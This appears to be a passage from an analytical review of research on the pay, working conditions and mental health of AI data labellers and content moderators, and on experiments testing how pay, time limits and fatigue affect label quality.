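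In the Philippines, vendors sometimes penalise a whole team when one member misses a target, and everyone may lose days off and holidays, according to GIZ, which draws on Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). These penalties make colleagues push each other to work faster, and could discourage a careful rater from stopping to raise a problem with the instructions. Equidem, a labour rights organisation, interviewed 113 data workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. In replies summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for Equidem's claims. Meta said it required the companies it works with to provide round-the-clock support on site.

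The pressure often starts with the client. One worker at Appen said that anyone who complained about the workload risked losing the job, and that managers would answer, "The client is the client; they pay us". Silva found that a single large client can provide 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor that dependent on one client may find it hard to ask for more time per item, even if its quality analysts think the labels need it.

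### Work without pay

Office staff do unpaid work too. Employees told Fairwork that Sama could leave rework, meetings and wellness sessions out of their paid hours. Sama then changed its policy to count all compulsory activities as working time. Moderators in the data-protection audit said that when the team was short-staffed, they had to stay until the queue was empty, sometimes after the buses had stopped.

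Unpaid rework could raise or lower the quality of labels. It penalises careless labelling, as withholding pay for failed check items does. But it also gives workers a reason not to report mistakes they notice later, because they would have to correct them without pay.

In the WageIndicator survey, women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. If a woman earned the average of 21,850 shillings a month for 45 paid hours a week, counting the unpaid hours would lower her pay from about 87 cents to 79 cents an hour. Some platforms pay much less. An officer of the Data Labelers Association told WageIndicator about one that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. Even at one second per task, a worker would earn only $1.08 an hour.

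### The case for the jobs

Many data workers defend the work while criticising the conditions. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that the technology companies "are providing us with work". Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, said her pay as a labeller was low, "but at least I was earning something". She attributed low wages to outsourcing rather than to the work itself, saying that people who work directly for Meta tend to be well paid. Nearly half of the Appen workers surveyed had stayed for three years or more.

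The value of a data job depends on what other work is available. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% for Kenyans aged 15 to 34, while Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9% for those aged 15 to 24. The age groups differ, but the gap is so large that the two sources must also be using different definitions of unemployment. A job at $1.20 an hour is a great improvement if two-thirds of young people have no income, but it might be only slightly better than their other options if most of them already have some work.

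Comparisons with average pay can also mislead, because a few high earners can raise an average well above what most people earn. Wilson and colleagues put Kenya's average at $540 a month, and Pidoux and colleagues put it at $590, but a data worker on $250 might still earn more than her neighbours. A more useful study would follow applicants for data jobs and compare the earnings of those who narrowly passed the entry test with the earnings of those who narrowly failed.

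For displaced office workers, the relevant comparison is their old salary. According to Teerakowitkajorn in *AI Labor in Asia*, a government wage official in the Philippines dismissed call-centre and data workers as "just minimum wage earners", and both groups demanded her resignation. If their pay is similar, a call-centre agent might lose little by moving to a salaried annotation job. The loss would be greater on a platform, where pay is uncertain and workers cover their own costs.

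### Who answered, and what nobody measured

None of these surveys used a random sample. Even a random sample of 57 respondents would have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, but the way people were recruited could skew the results more. Workers who join a labour group may be unhappier than their colleagues, or better informed. Those with the longest hours may have had no time to answer. WageIndicator ran its survey soon after more than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, which probably increased anxiety about the future.

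The Kenyan studies also overlap. Mophat Okinyi, a former data labeller and quality analyst at Sama, co-wrote the 134-worker survey, the moderators' questionnaire and the data-protection audit. His knowledge and contacts helped the researchers reach people who usually stay silent because of confidentiality agreements, but the same former Sama staff may appear in more than one study. Of the 68 people who named an employer in the moderators' questionnaire, 48 named Sama. The three studies therefore provide less independent evidence than their combined numbers suggest.

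Appen's Cavite survey invited staff through their employer. Only about 9% answered, and some may have feared that their managers would find out. Even so, respondents described financial worries and pressure to meet targets similar to those reported in Kenya, which makes it less likely that recruitment through labour groups explains all the Kenyan complaints.

Better samples are possible. *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey from 2025. If such surveys asked specifically about data labelling and included enough labellers, they could show how labellers' earnings compare with those of other people of the same age and education.

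None of the studies shows whether badly paid or hurried people produce worse labels, because none measured the accuracy of its respondents' labels. Vendors could test this with their own records, provided their scores measure accuracy properly. But the only performance rating that Tighanimine and colleagues describe was a zero, in a letter that gave the worker a raise of 1,400 shillings a month. Workers could also request their scores under data protection law, but they would have to do so soon after leaving. Teleperformance told one former employee that it had already deleted performance reviews, because it removes them 12 or 20 months after closing a worker's account.

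## Health studies of moderators and annotators

Most studies of data workers' health are about content moderators, whose jobs can involve watching murder, torture and child abuse. Researchers know much less about people who label street scenes or compare chatbot answers, and the rates of health problems found among moderators may not apply to them.

### Rates of trauma and depression

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and often stay on edge for months. Since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has recognised that repeatedly seeing disturbing images at work can cause PTSD.

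Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators for *I've Seen Enough*, recruiting them by emailing contractors' staff in India, the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cutoff for probable depression. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material and had unwanted memories of their work about 13 times in two weeks.

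The team also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Trained interviewers assessed both groups and gave them the questionnaires.

| Group | Method | PTSD | Depression or other mood disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | Questionnaire | 25.9% | 48.5% |
| 19 American moderators | Questionnaire | 26.3% | 42.1% |
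| 19 American moderators | Interview | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| 26 American labellers and support staff | Questionnaire | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| 26 American labellers and support staff | Interview | 0% | 0% |

Five of the American moderators passed the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. This may be partly because the questionnaire covered trauma from any time in a person's life, while the interviewers asked specifically about moderation. Nobody interviewed the international moderators, so the share with diagnosable PTSD could be well below 26%.

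Gauthier and colleagues describe the American moderators as eight times more likely than the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is based on three cases among the 19 moderators and none among the 26 people in the comparison group. If the job made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance that all three cases were moderators. Eleven moderators had ever had major depression, compared with seven people in the comparison group, but some of the moderators may have had it before they took the job. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group (38.5%) than among the moderators (10.5%).

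*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Most of them worked in Asia. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35% in an earlier survey that recruited moderators anonymously online. The earlier figure may be higher because unhappy moderators were keener to respond, or because the respondents were older and more often European.

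Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This fits the idea that more exposure does more harm, but people who are already distressed may also find more of what they see distressing.

Spence and DeMarco also offer rare evidence about call-centre workers who become moderators. Of the 160 moderators, 89 had moved from customer support, and half of those said the move had improved their wellbeing, perhaps because dealing with angry customers can also be a strain. But all of them were still moderating, so the study may have missed people who had left because the work made them seriously ill.

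### The Kenyan diagnoses

The highest published rate of PTSD comes from a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. In December 2024, lawyers for 185 former Facebook moderators filed medical reports with Nairobi's employment and labour relations court. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed the 144 who volunteered and diagnosed 81% of them with severe PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The diagnoses also included generalised anxiety and major depression, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

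That is about 117 people. Even if none of the 41 unassessed claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among all claimants would be 63%. A senior psychiatrist's assessment is also better evidence than a questionnaire score that a particular person is ill.

The assessments are much weaker evidence about moderators in general. There was no comparison group, and people who were ill had more reason to join the case, in which each claimant sought 50 million shillings for mental distress. The claimants had also been out of the job for about a year when they were assessed, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Losing their income may have made their health worse, especially for migrants who had expected to renew their work permits. But symptoms that are still severe after a year away from the images are unlikely to be a brief reaction.

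The claimants told Kanyanya they had reviewed graphic content for eight hours at a stretch, and sometimes ten hours a day. The international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study averaged three hours. Longer exposure could explain part of the difference in PTSD rates, but the two groups were recruited too differently to tell how much.

Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because the case was ongoing. It said its contracts with outside firms set expectations about counselling, and that moderators could blur images or view them in black and white.

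### Accounts from India and elsewhere

In February 2026 the Guardian investigated moderation work in India. One of the women it interviewed, 26-year-old Monsumi Murmu, viewed around 800 images and videos of violence and abuse a day from her village in Jharkhand, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate*. That would allow 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. She could hardly sleep for the first few months. Later the images stopped shocking her, and she described feeling "blank".

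The Guardian also contacted eight Indian annotation and moderation companies. Two said they provided psychological support, and the others said the work was not demanding enough to require it.

The sociologist Milagros Miceli told the newspaper that she had yet to see evidence of any moderator escaping psychological harm. The questionnaire results suggest that harm is less universal, since 74% of Gauthier and colleagues' international sample scored below the PTSD cutoff and about half scored below the cutoff for depression. Some of the people below these cutoffs may have been harmed in ways that the scales don't measure, such as the numbness Murmu described.

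Equidem also heard about PTSD and substance dependence in its interviews with data workers. *Trauma behind the algorithm* collects accounts from moderators, some of whom still felt mentally scarred years after leaving. Such accounts can reveal kinds of harm that a short questionnaire would miss, but not how common they are.

### Who stays long enough to be studied

Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Spence and DeMarco measured moderators' health before they started the job. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, which followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an American outsourcing company, from their first three months in the job. About 77% of them worked in Southeast Asia and 20% in India, but the study doesn't report separate results for the Philippines.

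All 311 were offered a resilience programme, with sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. The main outcome was secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. The scale runs from 10 to 50, and scores up to 22 count as low. Among the 131 moderators who completed three surveys, the average score was 20.2 in the first three months and 21.2 about a year later, a difference that could easily be chance. Burnout rose by 1.2 points on a similar scale.

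Savio and colleagues, who all worked for TaskUs, suggest that the programme helped to keep the moderators stable. However, their study had no untrained group for comparison. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience, so its moderators might have coped better than most people even without the training.

The other 180 moderators did not complete the third survey. Some had joined too late, while others had left the company or chosen not to respond. The published averages imply that these 180 people averaged 19.4 on the burnout score at the second survey, compared with 17.7 for those who completed the third. If burnt-out moderators were more likely to leave, the remaining group would look healthier than the workforce that started.

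The results for general stress are also less reassuring than they appear. Savio and colleagues found no significant change between one stage and the next, but they did not compare the first stage with the last because no moderator had a stress score for both. Moderators in their first three months averaged 12.0 out of 40, and those with 11 to 16 months in the job averaged 15.1. The gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups joined at different times and may have differed in other ways.

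TaskUs's screening test seems to identify people who will cope better. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that applicants' results predicted their later burnout and secondary traumatic stress. Stricter screening could therefore protect people, but it would also keep some displaced workers out of moderation jobs, perhaps including those already anxious or depressed from losing their previous jobs.

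### Annotators and preference raters

The 26 Americans in Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group come closest in these studies to a clinical sample of annotators, but they are a poor guide to annotators in Nairobi or Noida. More than half earned over $90,000 a year, and the group included customer service staff, whose work has its own stresses. Still, nearly a third of the group scored above the cutoff for depression even though they did not expect to see disturbing content, which is a reason not to assume that labelling is harmless.

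Preference raters have received even less attention, and none of these studies reports their health separately. Comparing two summaries of a business email carries little risk of trauma, but judging a chatbot's answers about suicide or sexual violence may carry much more. The risk may be higher still for red-teamers, who provoke a model into producing harmful content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how they then have to document the output and start again.

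Job titles do not reliably separate safe work from dangerous work. In the Kenyan survey of 134 data workers, most of whom labelled data, 60 saw graphic content every day. Raina Singh, another of the Guardian's interviewees, first reviewed text messages for signs of scams. Six months later, her employer moved her without notice to a project that involved child sexual abuse material. When she raised concerns, she was told that this was the data annotation her contract covered. A health study that grouped workers by contract would have counted her as an annotator.

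### Whether poor health makes labels worse

Severe PTSD and depression probably impair careful work, because both can make it hard to concentrate. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma*, a review concerned mainly with police staff who handle disturbing digital evidence, lists poorer job performance among the effects of secondary traumatic stress. But that general finding is not enough to estimate how many labels a distressed moderator gets wrong.

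*Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* found that familiarity with distressing posts can make moderators more resilient if they are in the right frame of mind, but that repeated exposure can also desensitise them. A desensitised moderator might judge a violent video more calmly, or might stop noticing how violent it is.

The type of error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose half the posts in a queue break the rules, and a healthy moderator correctly judges 84% of the posts that break them and 84% of those that don't. A second moderator has slept badly and judges a tenth of the posts at random. A third has become numb, so every post seems half a standard deviation less severe to her, in a model where perceived severity follows a bell curve.

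| Moderator | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Short of sleep | 19% | 19% | 81% |
| Numb | 31% | 7% | 81% |

A vendor that tracked only overall accuracy would give the last two moderators the same score, even though the numb moderator misses almost twice as many harmful posts as the healthy one. If many of her colleagues had become numb too, they would share her bias, and an automatic filter trained on their decisions would probably learn to let more violence through. Anxiety might instead make moderators remove too much.

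These numbers are invented. A similar bias can also arise without illness. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2025) found that moderators in India were more likely to remove problematic posts on some platforms because removal took two steps, while making a post less visible took four. Researchers who found that distressed moderators removed too many posts would first have to check that those moderators used the same software as the others.

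None of these health studies reports whether data workers with more symptoms produced less accurate labels. Gauthier and colleagues crudely checked how carefully people answered their questionnaire by including instructions such as choosing a particular answer, and they excluded 15 people who failed at least two of these checks. If distress makes people careless, the exclusions may have removed some of the most distressed moderators and lowered the reported rates. Comparing the excluded people's symptoms with everyone else's would have been a small first test of that link.

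Vendors could run a much better study, since they already score their moderators' decisions. TaskUs told its staff that their survey answers would not affect their performance ratings, which probably made the answers more honest. An outside researcher could still link the answers to the ratings with the moderators' consent and keep the results from their managers. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a study of about 100 moderators above the depression cutoff and 100 below it would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in average accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues' international sample was nearly that large.

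Even then, researchers could not be sure that poor health had lowered accuracy. A moderator who keeps missing her accuracy target may become depressed because she fears losing her bonus or her job. Researchers would need to measure health and accuracy several times to see which changed first.

### Blurring and greyscale

Meta says moderators can blur images or remove the colour. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reduces distress and whether it makes decisions less accurate, using American workers from Mechanical Turk. In the first experiment, 309 people judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against rules based on Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the images blurred, in greyscale or unaltered.

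Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither blurring nor greyscale reduced these unwanted memories. Many people who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images. Seventy per cent left them unaltered, and about half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. Those who chose blurring or greyscale fared no better on mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories. Yet most of the greyscale users believed it had reduced the images' effect on them, so a company that relied on moderators' opinions of the tool might overestimate its benefits.

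Accuracy was almost the same however people viewed the images, with groups identifying an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 clear violations. Anxiety rose by more than 4 points on a scale from 6 to 24 among people who chose blurring or greyscale, but this short spell of anxiety evidently did not stop them recognising obvious violations.

However, this test was easy. Lewitzka and colleagues also excluded people who made too many mistakes, including 55 in the first experiment. If blurring had caused some of those mistakes, the exclusions would have hidden part of its effect. The experiments had no borderline cases with a known answer, and the researchers did not report how quickly people worked. They also did not report whether the most anxious participants were less accurate, but others could check this using the public data.

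Earlier trials were more favourable to greyscale. In one that Lewitzka and colleagues describe, professional moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale or blurred ones for two more. Positive mood rose among the 76 who used greyscale and fell among the 37 who used blurring, which they found frustrating. Negative mood did not change in either group. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so some may have felt better because they expected the new version to help.

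Being able to adjust the blur may matter more than the blur itself. In another trial, people who could adjust it with a slider reported a better mood than those who saw unaltered images, while people with a fixed blur did not. *HateBuffer* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that blurring and greyscale also left accuracy about the same when moderators judged videos. Cartoon filters seemed to reduce negative emotions more. According to the review, moderators can finish sooner if the software explains why a post may break the rules.

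### Time limits and counselling

Unions want strict limits on how long moderators spend on harmful content, and UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* proposes them. None of these health studies tested such a limit directly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of exposure and symptoms. But most of the moderators they studied spent about four hours or less a day on distressing material, so the finding provides little evidence about the eight-hour stretches that the Kenyan claimants described.

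If a limit allowed moderators to spend only three hours of an eight-hour shift on violent content, the same queue would need 2.7 times as many people. The limit would create jobs for displaced workers only if there weren't enough harmless posts to fill the other five hours. It would also expose more people to the material, so it would reduce total harm only if long exposure does disproportionate damage.

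The evidence for counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. The comparison may understate the benefits, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. A third of the moderators said the services made them more productive, but nobody checked this against their output. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, whether or not they used the services.

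Pleasant distractions appear to help moderators little. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested pictures of baby animals and beautiful landscapes during moderators' breaks, and found that the accumulated effect of the work probably cancelled most of the benefit. Moderators felt worse the longer they had been doing the work.

Support also has to be available during working hours. TaskUs held its resilience sessions in paid time, and 80% to 90% of staff attended. University of Queensland researchers found that moderators in India rarely used mental health support even where it existed. Many were new graduates who saw the job as a way into the industry, and in a weak job market they were unlikely to complain about their conditions.

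## Experiments on pay, time limits and fatigue

Most experiments on how pay, speed and fatigue affect labels have used Mechanical Turk tasks that take a few minutes.

### More work or better work?

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered people on Mechanical Turk different rates for sorting traffic-camera pictures into chronological order. People offered higher rates did more sorting but were no more accurate. Watts later used the experiment to question whether higher salaries improve performance, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*.

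Mason and Watts thought the pay offered had shaped participants' idea of fair pay. Participants who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so they had no greater motivation to do it well. This explanation is plausible for people who have never sorted traffic pictures for money, but an annotator in Nairobi who knows that Americans earn $15 an hour for similar work already has another figure to compare the offer with.

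In a longer experiment, *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* varied the starting pay and raises of 359 Mechanical Turk workers over several rounds of work. Pay affected how satisfied they were and whether they came back, but here too it had little effect on how well they performed. The researchers think this is because clients can reject bad work, so anyone who submits a task will usually do it properly, even for very little money.

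Low pay can also leave a client with hardly any workers. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports offering 25 cents for a long task in which people learned to sort objects into categories. In 12 hours, the offer recruited one person, and two others gave up after the first part. In a later experiment that varied the pay for this kind of task, higher pay reduced drop-out but did not improve learning.

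Drop-out can lower the quality of a dataset even if pay doesn't affect how carefully raters work, and a ten-minute experiment cannot detect that loss. Suppose raters get 75% of their first 200 items right while they learn the rules, and 85% after that. A rater who leaves after 400 items averages 80%, compared with 84% for one who stays for 2,000.

Other studies did find that pay affects how people work. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, tested several pay schemes on Mechanical Turk and found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected effort and attention. Penn State researchers found that lower-paid workers were more likely to reduce their effort, according to Medical Xpress' *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (2018). These workers also tended to overestimate the task's importance, perhaps to justify doing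 it for so little.

Workers' accounts support these findings. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one worker explained that people try to make each task pay a decent hourly rate, so they will probably rush an underpaid one. This is the earnings target that Horton and Chilton observed, and if workers follow it, low pay should do the most harm when they depend on the income.

In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an IQ test and found that both very low and very high pay led to worse results. One possible reason is that well-paid tasks attract people who rush through them, so honest workers have to hurry too before the tasks run out. A vendor with a fixed staff would not have this problem.

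### Indian online workers

A payment that is trivial in one country can be a good wage in another. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, American and Indian workers alternated between pressing two keys as many times as they could in ten minutes. Everyone received $1, and some earned an extra cent for every 100 presses. Others received encouragement instead, such as a message that most people managed more than 2,000 presses.

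Money increased effort much more than encouragement did. But a re-analysis of the data, *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, found that money's advantage was smaller in India than in the United States. The pay was large enough for Indian workers to notice. The basic fee for ten minutes was about what Objectways' entry-level staff earn in an hour, and 2,000 presses would have added 20 cents, roughly what those staff earn in ten minutes. Perhaps the fee was already so generous that people in India worked hard without a bonus, or perhaps they responded more to encouragement. We can't infer much about accuracy in either case, because pressing keys, unlike rating, has no wrong answers.

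Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, looked at survey answers from both countries and found that pay affected the quality of Indian workers' answers. But a review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, reports that pay in that study generally made little difference to whether people answered related questions consistently. Consistency is a weak test of care, since someone who ticks "agree" all the way down a page can look consistent.

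### When effort can improve the answer

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) offers the best explanation of why these results conflict. The researchers paid 1,000 American workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted typos. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get another $1 however many typos they found. Others would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. The researchers also promised half of the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the original 50 cents.

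The table shows the average number of typos found, compared with people who had neither a bonus nor a guarantee.

| | 50 cents only | $1 extra for everyone | $1 extra for finding enough typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| One typo guarantees the 50 cents | −1.5 | about 0 | little different from the row above |

Tripling everyone's pay helped people find 1.3 more of the 20 typos, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. The conditional bonus worked equally well and cost less, because only some workers earned it. The statistical evidence for both results is moderate. After correction for the number of comparisons, each would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

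Guaranteeing the 50 cents lowered the quality of work by slightly more than the extra dollar raised it. Without a guarantee, workers have to guess how many typos they must find to avoid rejection, which would cost them the fee and damage their rating. An ordinary fixed payment on Mechanical Turk therefore works partly as a reward for quality. This may be why cutting the payment reduced quality so little in other experiments. It also means that low pay could do more harm where bad work carries no penalty.

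Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison on four different tasks. Accuracy bonuses helped on the tasks where people who spent longer did better, which they call "effort-responsive", and made no difference on the others. Suppose an article has 20 typos and each careful reading reveals half of those remaining. A proofreader would find 10 after one reading, 15 after two, and 17 or 18 after three, and so could earn a bonus by rereading. But rereading two chatbot answers that disagree about the dose of a drug won't help a rater who has no idea which dose is correct.

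When comparing two answers, a careful rater can notice that one ignored half of the question or contains an arithmetic error. More care won't help when raters lack the knowledge to spot an error or when the choice is a matter of taste. Better pay should therefore improve some preference labels but not others, and an average over the whole dataset would hide the difference.

Before raising pay, a developer could use Ho and colleagues' test to check whether raters who spend longer on an item judge it more accurately. The comparison can mislead if raters are slow because they are struggling. Comparing each rater's longer and shorter judgements on equally difficult items would be safer.

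### Bonuses, piece rates and hourly pay

Small bonuses seldom improve results. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial schemes on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses were 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment, and most made little difference. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students did worse on IQ questions with a very small bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, but better with a larger one.

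Two of the fourteen schemes stood out. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and these two schemes added almost half a correct answer, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One rewarded people for predicting others' answers, and the other penalised answers that disagreed with other people's. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

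Both schemes could backfire in preference comparisons where most raters share a bias, because a rater who knew the correct answer could lose money by choosing it.

Once a bonus is large enough to improve the quality of work, raising it further may have little effect. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment in which workers earned 1 cent per task plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good work. Quality was the same at every bonus level. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so workers offered it may have been trying as hard as they could. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonuses helped at all.

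The unit of payment also matters. In a second experiment, Mason and Watts gave people word puzzles and paid some for each word they found and others for each puzzle they completed. Paying per puzzle, which Mason and Watts called a quota, produced better work for less money. This quota was much gentler than those of outsourcing firms, because participants could stop whenever they liked and would lose only the payment for an unfinished puzzle.

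Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, compared payment schemes on a harder annotation task, marking the brief dips in a star's light that can reveal a planet. They found that clients could get faster work at lower quality by changing how they paid, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. A client that pays by the hour to protect quality risks paying for slow work that is no more accurate.

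A pay rise may improve performance more if workers see it as a favour. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on oDesk, a platform for larger freelance jobs, where people hired at $3 an hour and then unexpectedly given $4 outperformed those promised either $3 or $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such effect on Mechanical Turk. Even if the oDesk result is right, an employer can only do this once or twice before staff come to expect it.

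Fairness in pay between workers probably has a modest effect on effort. In *Paying Crowd Workers for Collaborative Work*, d’Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019) split the payment for joint audio transcription in different ways. Workers recognised unfair splits, but judged them less harshly when they benefited. Fair payment may have slightly increased their effort.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports the recent experiment closest to preference work on chatbots, though it tested items for checking raters' work, not different levels of pay. The 90 raters, recruited through the research platform Prolific, compared pairs of AI answers and could earn a bonus by passing the checks. Some checks looked like ordinary pairs but had one answer that was almost certainly better, while others openly told the rater which option to choose.

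Raters who passed all the ordinary-looking checks were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who failed any, and the gap was wider than for the obvious instructions. The researchers suggest that realistic checks influenced the raters' behaviour more, but such checks could also be better at identifying raters who were already careful. The researchers would have needed a group that did the same comparisons without a bonus to find out whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

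### Time limits

*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered easy and difficult questions online, with or without a timer. The timer made them much faster but lowered their accuracy by only one percentage point. The table also shows what these figures would mean over an hour at the same pace.

| Questions | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Correct answers per hour | Wrong answers per hour |
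|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no timer | 13.5 | 69% | 183 | 82 |
| Easy, timer | 10.4 | 68% | 235 | 111 |
| Difficult, no timer | 17.1 | 52% | 110 | 101 |
| Difficult, timer | 12.0 | 51% | 153 | 147 |

With the timer, a client would get 39% more correct answers per hour to the difficult questions. The extra five seconds that people took without it barely improved their accuracy, presumably because they either knew the answer or didn't. Response times also varied much less with the timer, which suggests that it mostly cut short a minority of very long deliberations. A stricter limit that also affected typical response times might have reduced accuracy more.

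Very short time limits do reduce accuracy. James cites a 2024 study by Lim and colleagues in which strict limits on viewing time made people worse at classifying images, though the effect shrank as they were given longer to look. Whether a limit does harm also depends on the task. The Appen annotator who tagged thousands of images a day might have had ten seconds for each, which could be plenty of time to recognise a lorry but far too little to outline one.

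James also warns that tight deadlines encourage people to rely on superficial cues, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. A vendor that tightened its time limit and saw agreement rise might wrongly conclude that the raters had improved.

Recent studies of people judging chatbot answers often set time limits but usually don't test their effects. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), participants deciding whether an AI model's answer was correct saw a warning after three minutes, and the platform submitted their response after four. Their pay depended mainly on accuracy, and the instructions warned them not to answer too quickly. Everyone had the same limits, so the results cannot show whether more time would have helped.

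In *HoT* (2025), a study of how highlighting facts affects people's ability to check AI reasoning, participants judged ten answers in at most 20 minutes. Some worked properly through most of the questions, then chose at random near the end to finish sooner. The researchers removed responses given in less than five seconds, which would catch the fastest clicking but not slightly slower guesses. Rushing can therefore start within 20 minutes of beginning work.

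The rule for handling timeouts also affects the labels. *HoT* counted any question that took longer than two minutes as a judgement that the answer was wrong. Suppose a rater runs out of time on 10% of questions and judges 80% of the rest correctly. Under this rule, she would be right about 82% of the wrong answers but only 72% of the correct ones. Timeouts would push every rater's errors in the same direction, so slow raters would share a bias towards marking answers wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* instead kept the participant's latest choice, or left the response blank if there wasn't one. Blanks reduce the amount of data and can leave difficult questions underrepresented, but they do not count against correct answers.

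### Fatigue

Experiments that randomly vary hours or breaks and then measure labels are much rarer than pay experiments. James reports that long sessions without breaks tire annotators and make their responses more variable. Averaging would remove much of this variation, but it would not remove a shift shared by many raters, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect strain causes. They distinguish changes within one person from lasting differences between raters, and researchers have studied the lasting differences much more. Detecting changes within a person requires comparing the same rater's labels at different times.

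The most detailed recent data on drift are observational. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students in South Africa as they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They worked in seven batches over about ten weeks. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch.

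Speed does not seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had levelled off. Longer tweets did not cause noticeably more disagreement either.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun to label on "autopilot", because they increasingly gave several tweets in a row the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But a change in the mix of labels could also lengthen the runs. If tweets arrive in random order, the expected length is

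1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

In the finished dataset, about 42% of the tweets were negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, which gives an expected run of 1.62 identical labels. A batch with 60% of one label, 30% of another and 10% of the third would give 1.85, even if the students considered every tweet carefully. The longer runs are therefore consistent with fatigue but don't prove it.

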